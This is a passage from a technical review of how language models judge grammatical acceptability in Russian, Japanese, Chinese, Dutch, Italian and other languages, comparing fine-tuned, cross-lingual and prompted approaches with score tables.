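| Error in the form of a word | 44.4% | 81.5% |
| Semantic error | 37.1% | 57.1% |

The classifier accepted good sentences more reliably than the students did, but it also accepted more bad ones. The largest gap, 37 percentage points, is for errors in the form of a word. Models tend to miss the error in "zvuk kopyt stal zvonchee", roughly "the sound of hooves became louderer". The correct comparative is "zvonche", which Russian speakers know is irregular, but "-ee" is the regular ending, so the wrong form resembles many correct ones. The exam sentences in the corpus also include colloquial forms like "ihnie" ("their"), which may be common in a model's training text and therefore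 likely to be accepted.

Semantic errors are hard for people too. Mikhailov and colleagues examined 250 sentences that every method got wrong and found that many contained indefinite pronouns. One such pronoun, "kogo-libo", makes "Ja ne ljublju kogo-libo" ("I don't love anyone") unacceptable.

Sentence length also seemed to matter. Models did slightly worse on longer sentences overall, but improved on those of 13 to 17 tokens. This group contains more machine-generated hallucinations, which are easier to spot, while the group of 10 to 12 tokens contains more errors in agreement and in the case endings that verbs require.

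### Japanese: nine models and twelve phenomena

Someya and colleagues compared seven Japanese models with two sizes of XLM-R:

| Model | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Tohoku BERT base | 0.350 | 0.247 |
| Tohoku BERT base, reading single characters | 0.236 | 0.164 |
| Tohoku BERT large | 0.346 | 0.309 |
| NICT BERT base | 0.360 | 0.329 |
| Waseda RoBERTa base | 0.404 | 0.355 |
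| Waseda RoBERTa large, shorter training texts | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Waseda RoBERTa large, longer training texts | 0.419 | 0.465 |
| XLM-R base | 0.172 | 0.176 |
| XLM-R large | 0.214 | 0.320 |

The best model scored 0.046 higher on examples from journal articles than on those from the textbooks it had trained on. Someya and colleagues take this as a sign that some models can extend what they learned from simple sentences to more complex ones. But they had removed disputed labels from the journal examples, which could explain the higher score even if the sentences were harder.

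They also point out that all the models that improved out of domain use the same tokenisation method, which may have helped. But Waseda's base model uses it too, and its score fell from 0.404 to 0.355.

Scores differ more between phenomena than between the two tests. The average MCC over all models was 0.599 on simple sentences from the journals and 0.248 on the other phenomena. The models did relatively well on the order and case endings of nouns, as in "John-ga hon-o yonda" ("John read a book"), which becomes unacceptable if "hon" ("book") takes "ni" instead of "o". They did worse on respectful verb forms and on words such as "daremo" ("nobody"), which in the construction tested needs a negative verb.

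Someya and colleagues suggest that the last two are difficult because they link words that are far apart. But their example with "daremo", "Daremo monku-o iw-anakat-ta" ("Nobody complained"), has only three words, the same number as the easy sentence about John's book. In the example about Professor Ito praising Mary, the verb is just as close to its subject. That sentence also requires knowledge of social status, which could be difficult however far apart the words are.

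Some of these scores are based on very few sentences. The out-of-domain data contain 12 sentences for words like "daremo", divided between development and testing. Someya and colleagues left out the results for control and raising as unreliable because there were only 11 sentences, and the same objection applies to the results for "daremo" and similar words. Binding, which concerns what pronouns and words like "himself" can refer to, has 101 sentences, but Someya and colleagues note that 93.1% of them are acceptable, which might explain the models' apparently good results.

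### Chinese and Dutch

Hu and colleagues trained models on the crowd labels of the Chinese corpus. On the development set, the large version of XLM-R had an MCC of 0.565 and a Chinese RoBERTa had 0.570, so pretraining mainly on Chinese brought almost no advantage. XLM-R scored 0.541 on the test set. The best test result, 0.590, came from an ensemble that combined the predictions of five Chinese models. Ensembles usually score higher than single models because some of the individual errors cancel out, so this result is not comparable with the averages of single models in Italian, Russian or Japanese.

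The Chinese model was noticeably better than XLM-R on passives, questions and sentences with modal words, which express meanings such as possibility or obligation. But the development set has only 9 sentences with modal words, so one answer changes the accuracy on them by 11 percentage points. The set has 86 questions, so the result on questions is better evidence of a real difference.

In both Chinese and English, XLM-R's score rose by a roughly similar amount with each doubling of the training set, from 10 to about 5,000 sentences. For the 2018 classifiers on CoLA, 300 sentences had been nearly enough, but Warstadt and colleagues had kept the pretrained part frozen, while Hu and colleagues adjusted the whole model. Corpus size may therefore matter more with the newer method, and the Italian, Russian and Chinese corpora differ in number of training sentences.

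Hu and colleagues also examined how a fine-tuned XLM-R represents sentences internally. Its first layers grouped sentences by general structure, for example putting questions together. In the later layers, the representations of acceptable and unacceptable sentences became more distinct. The classifier thus seems to use information about sentence structure to classify sentences, although it could group questions together without distinguishing well-formed ones from ill-formed ones.

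For Dutch, Abdi and colleagues announced a comparison of Dutch-only and multilingual models at a conference in 2024, but their abstract gives no scores. One of two relevant results on the model-sharing site Hugging Face is from *bertje-dutch-cola*, a Dutch BERT fine-tuned on the corpus, which reached 77.9% accuracy in a single run. If this was measured on the development set, where half of the sentences are acceptable, the MCC is at least 0.56.

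*mbert-englishxdutch-cola*, on Hugging Face, is a multilingual BERT trained on the English and Dutch corpora together. Its accuracy is 62.5% and its MCC is 0.249. The page doesn't name the evaluation set, but the two figures are consistent with a set that has equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, so it was probably a Dutch one. The Dutch model appears to score far higher, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to multilingual pretraining, because the multilingual model was also trained on English labels, with a different learning rate and batch size.

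### Why monolingual models usually win

In most of these experiments, a model pretrained mainly on the test language scored higher than XLM-R:

| Language and test | Monolingual model | MCC | Multilingual model | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, in-domain | Italian BERT | 0.603 | XLM-R base | 0.440 |
| Russian, in-domain | ruRoBERTa (large) | 0.53 | XLM-R base | 0.22 |
| Japanese, in-domain | Waseda RoBERTa base | 0.404 | XLM-R base | 0.172 |
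| Japanese, in-domain | Waseda RoBERTa large | 0.461 | XLM-R large | 0.214 |
| Chinese, development set | Chinese RoBERTa | 0.570 | XLM-R large | 0.565 |

An obvious explanation is that a multilingual model has to divide its capacity among many languages and is often trained on less text in each. Mikhailov and colleagues attribute the Russian result to the amount of Russian text in pretraining, which could be five times as large for ruRoBERTa as for XLM-R, but they note that they did not test this. Testing it would require models that differ only in the amount of text, which controlled studies of pretraining can provide.

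The models also differ in size. ruRoBERTa has 355 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training, while XLM-R base has 278 million. When Mikhailov and colleagues fine-tuned the large XLM-R, which has 550 million, it scored 0.36 on the Russian in-domain test, narrowing the gap to ruRoBERTa from 0.31 to 0.17. A large multilingual model can also beat a much smaller monolingual one. RemBERT, with 575 million parameters, scored 0.44 on the whole Russian test set, slightly above Russian BERT's 0.42.

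The Japanese results come closer to a fair comparison. Waseda's base model and XLM-R base both have 12 layers of the same width, so the number and size of the layers can't explain the 0.232 difference in their scores. But the models were pretrained on different texts, and they also split up Japanese, which is written without spaces, in different ways. For the Waseda models, a separate program divides the text into words before the tokeniser splits these into smaller pieces. XLM-R's tokeniser works directly on the unsegmented text, and its vocabulary also covers all the model's other languages.

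Tokenisation can matter a great deal even within one language. Tohoku University's two base models have the same number and size of layers and were both pretrained on Japanese Wikipedia, but one reads single characters and the other reads longer pieces of words. The character model scored 0.236 in-domain and the other scored 0.350. This difference of 0.114 is half the gap between Waseda's base model and XLM-R base, though it doesn't show that tokenisation explains half of that gap, since XLM-R doesn't read single characters.

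A researcher who replaces a monolingual model with XLM-R thus usually changes the pretraining text, model size and tokeniser all at once. The comparison can still help someone choose a model for a Russian classifier, but it gives much weaker evidence that learning many languages harms a model's knowledge of Russian grammar.

### One model, two languages and three different gaps

Using the same multilingual model for every language seems to solve this problem. Three teams fine-tuned XLM-R base on English and tested it on English, and did the same for Italian. Trotta and colleagues and Mikhailov and colleagues both report test scores. The third team's figures, from Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, are for the in-domain English and the Italian development sets:

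| Team | Epochs | English MCC | Italian MCC | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trotta and colleagues | 12 | 0.453 | 0.440 | 0.013 |
| Cherniavskii and colleagues | 4 | 0.517 | 0.397 | 0.120 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | up to 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The results in the first and last rows come from the same pretrained model, XLM-R, with training sentences from the same two corpora, but the procedure for turning XLM-R into a classifier differed. The first row might suggest that XLM-R is about equally good at English and Italian grammar, while the last row suggests that it is much better at English.

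Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference of 0.19 between the two average Italian test scores. Trotta and colleagues averaged three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.054, and Mikhailov and colleagues averaged ten, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A few failed runs cannot explain the lower score either. If some of the ten runs had scored 0 and the others 0.44, an average of 0.25 would come with a standard deviation of about 0.22, not 0.08, so most of the runs must have scored well below 0.44.

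The cause of the difference in scores is unknown, because none of the teams changed one setting at a time. Training for 12 epochs gives a classifier more time to learn from the rare unacceptable sentences, but Cherniavskii and colleagues trained for only four and scored 0.434 on the Italian test set, almost the same as Trotta and colleagues. Trotta and colleagues used a single learning rate, while Mikhailov and colleagues tried three learning rates, two batch sizes and three values of a setting that keeps the weights small, and chose the best combination on the development set. With this wider search, Mikhailov and colleagues scored higher than Trotta and colleagues on English but lower on Italian.

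The gap also depends on which multilingual model the researcher picks. Mikhailov and colleagues used the same search for four of them:

| Model | English, in-domain | Italian | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| XLM-R base | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| XLM-R large | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| RemBERT | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

XLM-R base is the exception. Its low score on Italian is probably due more to how it was fine-tuned than to how much Italian was in its pretraining data, because XLM-R large, pretrained on the same kind of multilingual web text, scored twice as high. All four models did better on English, but the test sets differ in their sentences, their base rates and how they were split, so the consistently higher scores don't establish that the models are better at judging English.

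Changing the training recipe can even reverse the ranking of a monolingual and a multilingual model. In Trotta and colleagues' experiments, Italian BERT scored 0.163 higher than XLM-R base. On the same test set, Cherniavskii and colleagues got 0.382 from an Italian BERT and 0.434 from XLM-R base.

### One recipe for every language

Researchers could avoid some of these differences by training every classifier in the same way. In 2025, Beauchemin and Khoury trained a BERT-type model for each of eight languages, using four epochs, the same learning rate and ten runs. The English classifier scored 0.544, the Swedish 0.467, the Italian 0.446, the Norwegian 0.560 and the Japanese only 0.067.

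The Japanese model, a version of Tohoku's BERT, was 73.2% accurate on a test set where 73.3% of the sentences are acceptable, so it did no better than accepting every sentence. Someya and colleagues had scored 0.247 with another version of Tohoku's base model on a similar set of journal examples, after trying three learning rates and dropping failed runs. Beauchemin and Khoury used one learning rate and monitored accuracy instead of MCC during training, which may have favoured versions that accepted nearly everything.

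Another of their results suggests that the Japanese models' attention weights contained information about acceptability that their output layers made little use of. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each word when it processes another. The result comes from a method by Cherniavskii and colleagues, which treats these weights as a network of links between words, measures features such as the number of links and loops, and gives the measurements to a simple classifier. With this method, the same fine-tuned models scored 0.230, higher than with their own output layers.

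The method helped much less where ordinary fine-tuning had worked. Beauchemin and Khoury found that it raised the Swedish score from 0.467 to 0.475 and lowered the Italian score from 0.446 to 0.422. Cherniavskii and colleagues had reported gains of up to 0.24, but that figure comes from the Italian development set, where Italian BERT's score rose from 0.351 to 0.597. On the test set, it rose only from 0.382 to 0.424.

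Beauchemin and Khoury also trained a single XLM-R base on all eight languages at once. It scored below the monolingual models in English, Swedish, Italian, Russian and Norwegian, but reached 0.328 in Japanese. About two-thirds of its training sentences were Norwegian, and it came closest to the monolingual model in that language, with 0.505 against 0.560. Identical settings therefore didn't give the languages equal conditions. It would be fairer to search for good settings separately in each language, with the same number of attempts, and to publish every run's score so that readers can see where training failed.

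## Training in one language and testing in another

English has thousands of labelled sentences, and most languages have none. If a classifier trained on English could judge Russian or Chinese, researchers would not need to build a corpus for every language. They test this with zero-shot transfer, in which a multilingual model is fine-tuned on labelled sentences in one language and tested in another without labelled examples from the test language.

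It isn't obvious that a classifier trained in one language should work in another, because the rules differ. For instance, no English sentence shows that Chinese "ba" can occur with the verb for "hate" but not with the verb for "fear". A classifier trained on English could reject the bad Chinese sentence only if the model had learned the rule in pretraining, or if the sentence were odd in some general way shared with unacceptable English sentences. Transfer does occur, but its strength depends heavily on the model and the test set.

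### English and Italian

Trotta and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R base on the English corpus, on the Italian one and on both together. These are the average MCCs on the in-domain tests:

| Training sentences | Italian test | English test |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.440 | 0.114 |
| English | 0.114 | 0.453 |
| Both | 0.517 | 0.508 |

Transfer was weak in both directions, with a score of 0.114 in each. The English-trained classifier's score on Italian varied little between its three runs (standard deviation 0.027), but the Italian-trained classifier's score on English varied so much (standard deviation 0.136) that the true average could be 0.

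Training on both languages raised the score by 0.077 in Italian and 0.055 in English. But Trotta and colleagues trained for 12 epochs each time, so the model trained on both corpora went through about twice as many sentences. Some of the gain may come from the longer training.

### Two kinds of Russian test

Mikhailov and colleagues fine-tuned four multilingual models on the English, Italian and Russian corpora separately and tested each of them in all three languages. They chose the training settings using only the training language. Multilingual BERT transferred almost nothing, with no score above 0.09 in a new language. The two largest models did better:

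| Model | Training language | English, in-domain | English, out-of-domain | Italian | Russian, in-domain | Russian, machine-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | English | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| XLM-R large | Italian | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| XLM-R large | Russian | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| RemBERT | English | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
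| RemBERT | Italian | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| RemBERT | Russian | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

On the in-domain Russian sentences, which come from linguists and school exams, models trained on English or Italian scored only 0.13 to 0.20. A simple classifier that counts words and short word sequences, trained on Russian labels, scored 0.17. But on the machine-generated Russian sentences, English training worked about as well as Russian training, and for XLM-R base it worked better (0.30 compared with 0.20).

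Mikhailov and colleagues attribute the weak in-domain transfer to the differences between Russian and the other two languages. Those differences can't be the whole explanation, because RemBERT transferred much better from Russian to English than from English to Russian. It scored 0.17 when trained on English and tested on in-domain Russian, but 0.46 when trained on Russian and tested on English. The second score is higher than the 0.41 it got when trained and tested on in-domain Russian.

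The kinds of error probably matter more. One unacceptable in-domain sentence, "Zavtra budem ezdit' vo Vneshtorgbank" ("Tomorrow we will go to Vneshtorgbank"), uses a verb for repeated trips where Russian needs one for a single trip. English verbs for "go" don't make this distinction. By contrast, one machine-generated sentence about PhD theses ends with "pod rukovodstvom" ("under the supervision of") without naming a supervisor, which is just as wrong in English.

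The machine-generated test also removes an advantage of the Russian-trained models. On the in-domain test, they can benefit from having learned patterns particular to the same books and exams, whereas none of the models trained on machine-generated sentences. Near parity on the machine-generated test therefore doesn't show that English labels are as good as Russian ones for learning to judge Russian.

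RemBERT transferred to English much better than XLM-R large did. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, warn that the usual measures confuse better transfer with better accuracy in the training language. RemBERT led by 0.05 when both models were trained and tested on in-domain Russian, but by 0.22 when they were trained on Russian and tested on in-domain English, so better general accuracy is unlikely to explain all of its lead in English. Unstable training might explain part of that lead, since XLM-R large's English score after training on Russian had a standard deviation of 0.12.

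### How many English examples help with Chinese

In their experiment with different amounts of English and Chinese training data, Hu and colleagues also tested XLM-R large on the language it had not been trained on, using the same amount of computation each time. When the model was trained on English and tested on Chinese, the score jumped at 256 examples, but there was no such jump in the other direction. In both directions, the gains slowed markedly after 1,024 examples, while the scores for training and testing in the same language kept rising.

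Hu and colleagues think models must learn some aspects of acceptability in pretraining, because English and Chinese syntax are too different for fine-tuning to transfer the rules from one to the other. On this view, a few hundred English sentences are enough to show the model what the task is, and additional sentences mostly teach it details of English.

The plateau fits this account, but it might also fit a simpler one, in which the classifier learns a crude signal of odd wording from a few hundred examples and gains little from more. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from two datasets how much of the ability comes from pretraining and how much from transfer during fine-tuning. The jump at 256 is weaker evidence than the plateau because it appears in only one direction.

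### Ten languages

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the ten languages of their benchmark, MELA. They fine-tuned XLM-R large on one language at a time and tested it on all ten development sets, with seven runs for each. The last two columns average the results over the other nine languages:

| Language | Training sentences | Trained and tested in this language | Trained in this language, tested in the others | Trained in the others, tested in this language |
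|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8,551 | 0.717 | 0.293 | 0.316 |
| Russian | 7,869 | 0.472 | 0.283 | 0.158 |
| Italian | 7,801 | 0.538 | 0.233 | 0.158 |
| Chinese | 6,072 | 0.527 | 0.260 | 0.308 |
| German | 500 | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.154 |
| Spanish | 500 | 0.268 | 0.209 | 0.207 |
| Icelandic | 500 | 0.251 | 0.152 | 0.171 |
| Japanese | 500 | 0.336 | 0.134 | 0.219 |
| French | 500 | 0.297 | 0.130 | 0.155 |
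| Arabic | 500 | 0.374 | 0.086 | 0.159 |

The number of training sentences matters less than one might expect. When trained on 500 German sentences, the model scored almost as high in other languages as when trained on 7,801 Italian sentences. In Spanish and Japanese, it scored higher after training on 8,551 English sentences than after training on 500 sentences in the language being tested.

The results for individual language pairs don't support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that German and Spanish transfer well because the benchmark includes related languages. After training on Spanish, the model scored 0.388 on Chinese and 0.355 on English, but only 0.177 on Italian and 0.114 on French, which are close relatives of Spanish. Training on German also transferred best to Chinese. Zhang and colleagues attribute Arabic's low average to the lack of a related language among the other nine,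 but Japanese also lacks one and transferred slightly better than French.

XLM-R transferred best to English and Chinese, where its average scores were about twice those in Italian, Russian or German. It may have learned these two languages better, or their unacceptable sentences may be easier to recognise. The Chinese labels, for example, come from ordinary speakers, so the unacceptable sentences are ones that sounded wrong to most of those speakers.

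Every score in the full results is above 0, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that transfer is possible between any two of the languages. But they tested the model repeatedly during training and reported its best median score on the development set, which can turn chance variation into a small positive score. The 0.031 from Arabic to Russian is therefore weak evidence of transfer. The procedure doesn't seem to have inflated the larger scores much, since the same model scored 0.282 from English to Italian here and 0.30 in Mikhailov and colleagues' stricter experiment.

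Zhang and colleagues also trained XLM-R on mixtures of languages. One mixture contained equal numbers of sentences from all ten languages, and another left out the test language. Adding sentences raised the scores even when none were in the test language, except in French, where the scores levelled off at about 0.10. In Italian, Japanese and Arabic, including the test language made little difference.

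Sentences in those three languages may still be useful for training. The test language made up only a tenth of the full mixture, so leaving it out removed just 50 of the 500 sentences. Training on 500 sentences of Arabic alone gave the model an MCC of 0.374, compared with an average of 0.159 after training on one of the other languages.

### Larger models and mixed training

Xing, Huang and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Linguistic Acceptability Judgments of Large Language Models in Multilingual Contexts*, a 2025 conference paper, tested whether larger models transfer better. They fine-tuned Suzume-Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have more than ten times as many parameters as XLM-R large. Each model trained on the language of the test, on English alone, or on English, Chinese, Japanese and Russian together. These are the MCCs on the development sets:

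| Model | Training | Chinese | Japanese, textbooks and handbooks | Japanese, journals | Russian, in-domain | Russian, machine-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzume | test language | 0.558 | 0.310 | 0.371 | 0.354 | 0.389 |
| Suzume | English | 0.380 | 0.117 | 0.401 | 0.114 | 0.343 |
| Suzume | all four | 0.521 | 0.311 | 0.418 | 0.370 | 0.454 |
| Qwen | test language | 0.626 | 0.426 | 0.478 | 0.463 | 0.481 |
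| Qwen | English | 0.460 | 0.246 | 0.413 | 0.187 | 0.400 |
| Qwen | all four | 0.621 | 0.419 | 0.409 | 0.486 | 0.495 |

The larger models show the same contrast between the two kinds of Russian sentence, and transfer to the in-domain sentences was no better than in 2022. Similarly, in Japanese, English training worked poorly for examples from textbooks and handbooks but much better for those from journal articles, where Suzume scored higher after English training than after Japanese training.

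The two tests with better transfer both use sentences from sources that are absent from the training set, so models trained on the test language have less of an advantage. Native speakers also confirmed the labels in both tests, so transfer may work best for violations that are obvious to most people. English is an exception, because models transfer to it well even though its labels come only from linguists.

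Xing and colleagues report that training on English made the models favour one label in other languages. Suzume was 73.8% accurate on in-domain Russian, close to the 74.5% it would get by accepting every sentence. That accuracy and its MCC of 0.114 together imply that it caught only about one in nine unacceptable sentences. The cutoff may be part of the problem, because a model that learned its cutoff from English could score most unacceptable Russian sentences lower than acceptable ones and still accept nearly all of them.

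They also conclude that training on several languages clearly helps with Japanese and Russian. The scores support this for Russian, which improved in all four comparisons, but not for Japanese. Qwen's score on the Japanese journal examples fell from 0.478 to 0.409, and neither model improved noticeably on the textbook and handbook examples.

Beauchemin and Khoury were more pessimistic. They trained XLM-R base on eight languages together and saw no sign that learning from one language helped it with another. But they compared it with separate monolingual BERT models, not with XLM-R trained on one language at a time, so their experiment can't show whether the additional languages helped or hurt.

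### Grammar from pretraining or shared cues

Transfer has two main explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the model the task, so that it can apply the grammar it learned for each language in pretraining. Or the classifier may learn cues that unacceptable sentences share across datasets, such as unlikely wording or missing words, and may need little knowledge of grammar to use them.

The pretraining explanation requires the model to contain grammatical information before it is fine-tuned on acceptability labels. Zhang and colleagues checked this with edge probing, training small classifiers to predict properties of words and phrases from XLM-R's internal representations, including parts of speech and the grammatical relation between two words. On six English tasks, the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, was 86.0 before fine-tuning and between 86.6 and 87.6 after fine-tuning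 on English, Italian, Russian or Chinese judgements. The largest gain was in semantic roles, which concern who did what to whom, where the score rose from 77.9 to 82.3 after fine-tuning on English.

So XLM-R already encoded most of the information before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it acquires some more syntactic knowledge from acceptability judgements, but the gains are small, and the researchers did not compare them with the effect of fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Their results also don't show that the acceptability classifier uses the syntactic information.

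Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested the pretraining explanation more directly. They left the language models unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal representations. For training, they used ordinary English sentences and copies in which a program had inserted, deleted or shuffled words, with no examples from linguists. They then tested the probe in six other languages.

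They measured the results with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the measure needs no cutoff. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, the best of the four models they tested in other languages, compared with using sentence probability adjusted for length:

| Test language | English-trained probe | Sentence probability |
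|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Dutch | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Since the models did not change, the information the probe used must have come from pretraining. The habits of linguistics textbooks can't explain this transfer, because the probe never trained on them. Unlikely wording alone can't explain it either, because the probe did better than sentence probability in every language. The probe also wasn't simply detecting strange meanings, since it did worse than probability at telling plausible English sentences from implausible but grammatical ones.

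But the probe may still rely partly on detecting disrupted word sequences, which doesn't require knowledge of each language's rules. It did best in Swedish, where the test was ScaLA, whose unacceptable sentences also come from deleting and swapping words. Its scores on linguists' examples in Italian and Japanese were lower but still well above chance, and they are better evidence that it detects other kinds of error. Wang and colleagues also found that probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English one.

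A probe trained on English could respond to violations of rules that English doesn't have if models represent ungrammaticality in a similar way whichever rule a sentence breaks. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found evidence for this within English. They subtracted the average representation of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and used the resulting direction to classify new sentences. Directions computed from one grammatical phenomenon often worked for others.

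To check whether the directions merely reflected probability, Li and Kim computed them from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. None of the 25 models lost more than 3.2 percentage points of average accuracy as a result. The directions also responded to some properties other than grammar, such as plausibility, but much less often. They generalised only partly across languages.

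These studies make it unlikely that transfer depends entirely on shared cues, but the Russian results suggest that such cues contribute. Transfer was strongest for machine-generated sentences, many of which contain repetitions or nonsense that would be odd in any language. A measure based on the probabilities from a Russian language model also did better on these sentences (an MCC of 0.30) than on the in-domain ones (0.19), which fits the idea that many of them can be detected by their unlikely wording. Counting familiar words and phrases doesn't explain the result, because the simple Russian classifier that scored 0.17 in-domain scored −0.02 on the machine-generated sentences.

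Researchers don't yet know how much each explanation contributes. The fine-tuning studies report transfer results only as overall scores, so they don't show whether an English-trained classifier detects violations of rules that English lacks. Researchers could test such a classifier on Japanese sentences in which a respectful verb has the wrong person as its subject, paired with acceptable sentences of about the same probability. If it reliably told them apart, that would be strong evidence that it was using Japanese grammar learned in pretraining.

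## Prompting a language model for a judgement

Prompting needs no training sentences, so a researcher with a hundred labelled sentences in Fijian can test any model that follows instructions. But the researcher has to decide how to word the question, which language to ask it in, how many labelled examples to show and how to turn the reply into a label. With some models, these choices determine whether the score is good or near chance.

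### Asking the question and reading the answer

Xing and colleagues asked models to determine a sentence's "linguistic acceptability" by choosing between (A) acceptable and (B) unacceptable. In *M-GATE*, models must state in one word, yes or no, whether there are "any grammar or spelling issues". These questions aren't equivalent, because a grammatical sentence with a bizarre meaning could be unacceptable and still have no grammar or spelling issues. "Yes" means that the sentence is bad in *M-GATE*, but it would mean that the sentence is good if the question were "Is this sentence acceptable?" A model that tends to answer "yes" would therefore reject too many sentences under the first prompt and accept too many under the second.

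*M-GATE* uses the same English prompt for all 30 languages and changes only the test sentence. It argues that many real systems also combine English instructions with text in other languages. English instructions also made the replies easier to process, because the program that interpreted them failed on more replies when the instructions were in the test language and asked for an English answer.

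Even a strict format doesn't guarantee a usable reply. If a reply doesn't begin with "yes" or "no", the *M-GATE* program sends the reply alone to a second model, which identifies the answer it expresses. This happened with fewer than 2% of replies, and its builders found no mistakes when they checked about 50 of these cases per language. An empty reply counts as wrong.

A researcher can also measure the probability the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Suppose a model is asked whether sentences are acceptable, and it gives "yes" a probability of about 0.95 for good sentences and 0.70 for bad ones. Its written answer will always be "yes", for an MCC of 0, although a cutoff of 0.8 would separate the two groups perfectly. This is still prompting, because the probabilities are those of the answer, not of the test sentence. The method requires access to the model's probabilities,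 which companies don't always provide, and it doesn't work directly for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

### From chance to GPT-4o

In 2023, Hu and colleagues prompted four sizes of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, with Chinese and English sentences. They showed it zero, one or five labelled examples, and its MCC never rose above 0.07 in either language. Many of the scores were exactly 0, so the model had probably given every sentence the same answer. ChatGPT did no better without examples, but improved dramatically with one:

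| Labelled examples in the prompt | Chinese (CoLAC) | English (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.026 | −0.034 |
| 1 | 0.428 | 0.547 |
| 5 | 0.478 | 0.646 |

The one example sentence probably showed ChatGPT what kind of judgement or answer the researchers wanted, since one sentence can't teach a model Chinese grammar. The score without examples is therefore almost no evidence of its grammatical knowledge. With five examples, ChatGPT still scored below the fine-tuned XLM-R's 0.565 on the same Chinese sentences.

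Zhang and colleagues got a very different pattern when they tested GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time. Without any examples, it scored 0.646 in English but only 0.170 in Chinese. Two Chinese examples raised the Chinese score to 0.253, still far below the 0.428 that ChatGPT had reached with one example in the earlier study. The two studies used different English test sentences, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Zhang and colleagues had also compared several prompts and kept the one that worked best on development sentences. A change of prompt is a more plausible explanation than a sudden improvement in the model's English for why the English score without examples was no longer at chance.

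Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on all ten languages of MELA. The table compares it with an XLM-R fine-tuned on the training sentences of all ten:

| Language | XLM-R, fine-tuned | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, two examples in the test language | GPT-4o, two English examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.606 | 0.691 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| Chinese | 0.549 | 0.624 | 0.590 | 0.548 |
| Italian | 0.535 | 0.530 | 0.549 | 0.525 |
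| Russian | 0.494 | 0.552 | 0.592 | 0.530 |
| Spanish | 0.341 | 0.581 | 0.614 | 0.526 |
| Japanese | 0.293 | 0.503 | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| Icelandic | 0.354 | 0.406 | 0.436 | 0.316 |
| French | 0.190 | 0.370 | 0.372 | 0.395 |
| German | 0.267 | 0.366 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Arabic | 0.141 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.301 |

When prompted without examples, GPT-4o beat XLM-R in every language except Italian, where the two were almost equal. Its lead averaged 0.16 in the six languages for which XLM-R had only 500 training sentences and 0.05 in the other four.

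The amount of text in a language doesn't explain the order of the scores. German accounts for about 6% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining, and Icelandic for about 0.04%. Yet GPT-4o scored higher in Icelandic than in German. This is probably because the German book contains subtler examples, or judgements that more speakers would dispute, rather than because GPT-4o is better at Icelandic grammar.

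Two examples in the test language improved GPT-4o's score in every language but Chinese, usually by a few hundredths. English examples gave lower scores than examples in the test language in eight of the nine other languages, and in six of them they gave lower scores than no examples. In Icelandic, they lowered the score by 0.09. English examples may make the model too strict or too lenient in another language.

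For some open models, examples made a much larger difference. Without examples, the 13-billion-parameter Baichuan2-Base answered "unacceptable" to every sentence under every prompt that Zhang and colleagues tried. With two examples in the test language, it scored 0.47 in Chinese and 0.46 in English. mTk scored only 0.05 in English without examples, even though its training data included CoLA.

GPT-4o seems much less sensitive to wording than GPT-3.5, though the evidence comes from only two prompts. Xing and colleagues tested it on the same 516 English sentences as Zhang and colleagues, using their own prompt, and got 0.682 compared with 0.691. In Chinese, where the teams used different parts of the same corpus, they got 0.622 and 0.624.

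### Four languages and eight models

Xing and colleagues compared eight models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Russian without examples. These are the MCCs for six of them on development sentences:

| Model | English, in-domain | Chinese | Japanese, textbooks and handbooks | Japanese, journals | Russian, in-domain | Russian, machine-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.622 | 0.405 | 0.660 | 0.444 | 0.543 |
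| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.400 | 0.675 | 0.412 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.738 | 0.636 | 0.364 | 0.600 | 0.269 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.716 | 0.537 | 0.336 | 0.511 | 0.342 | 0.507 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.653 | 0.449 | 0.289 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.421 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.650 | 0.507 | 0.293 | 0.484 | 0.303 | 0.492 |

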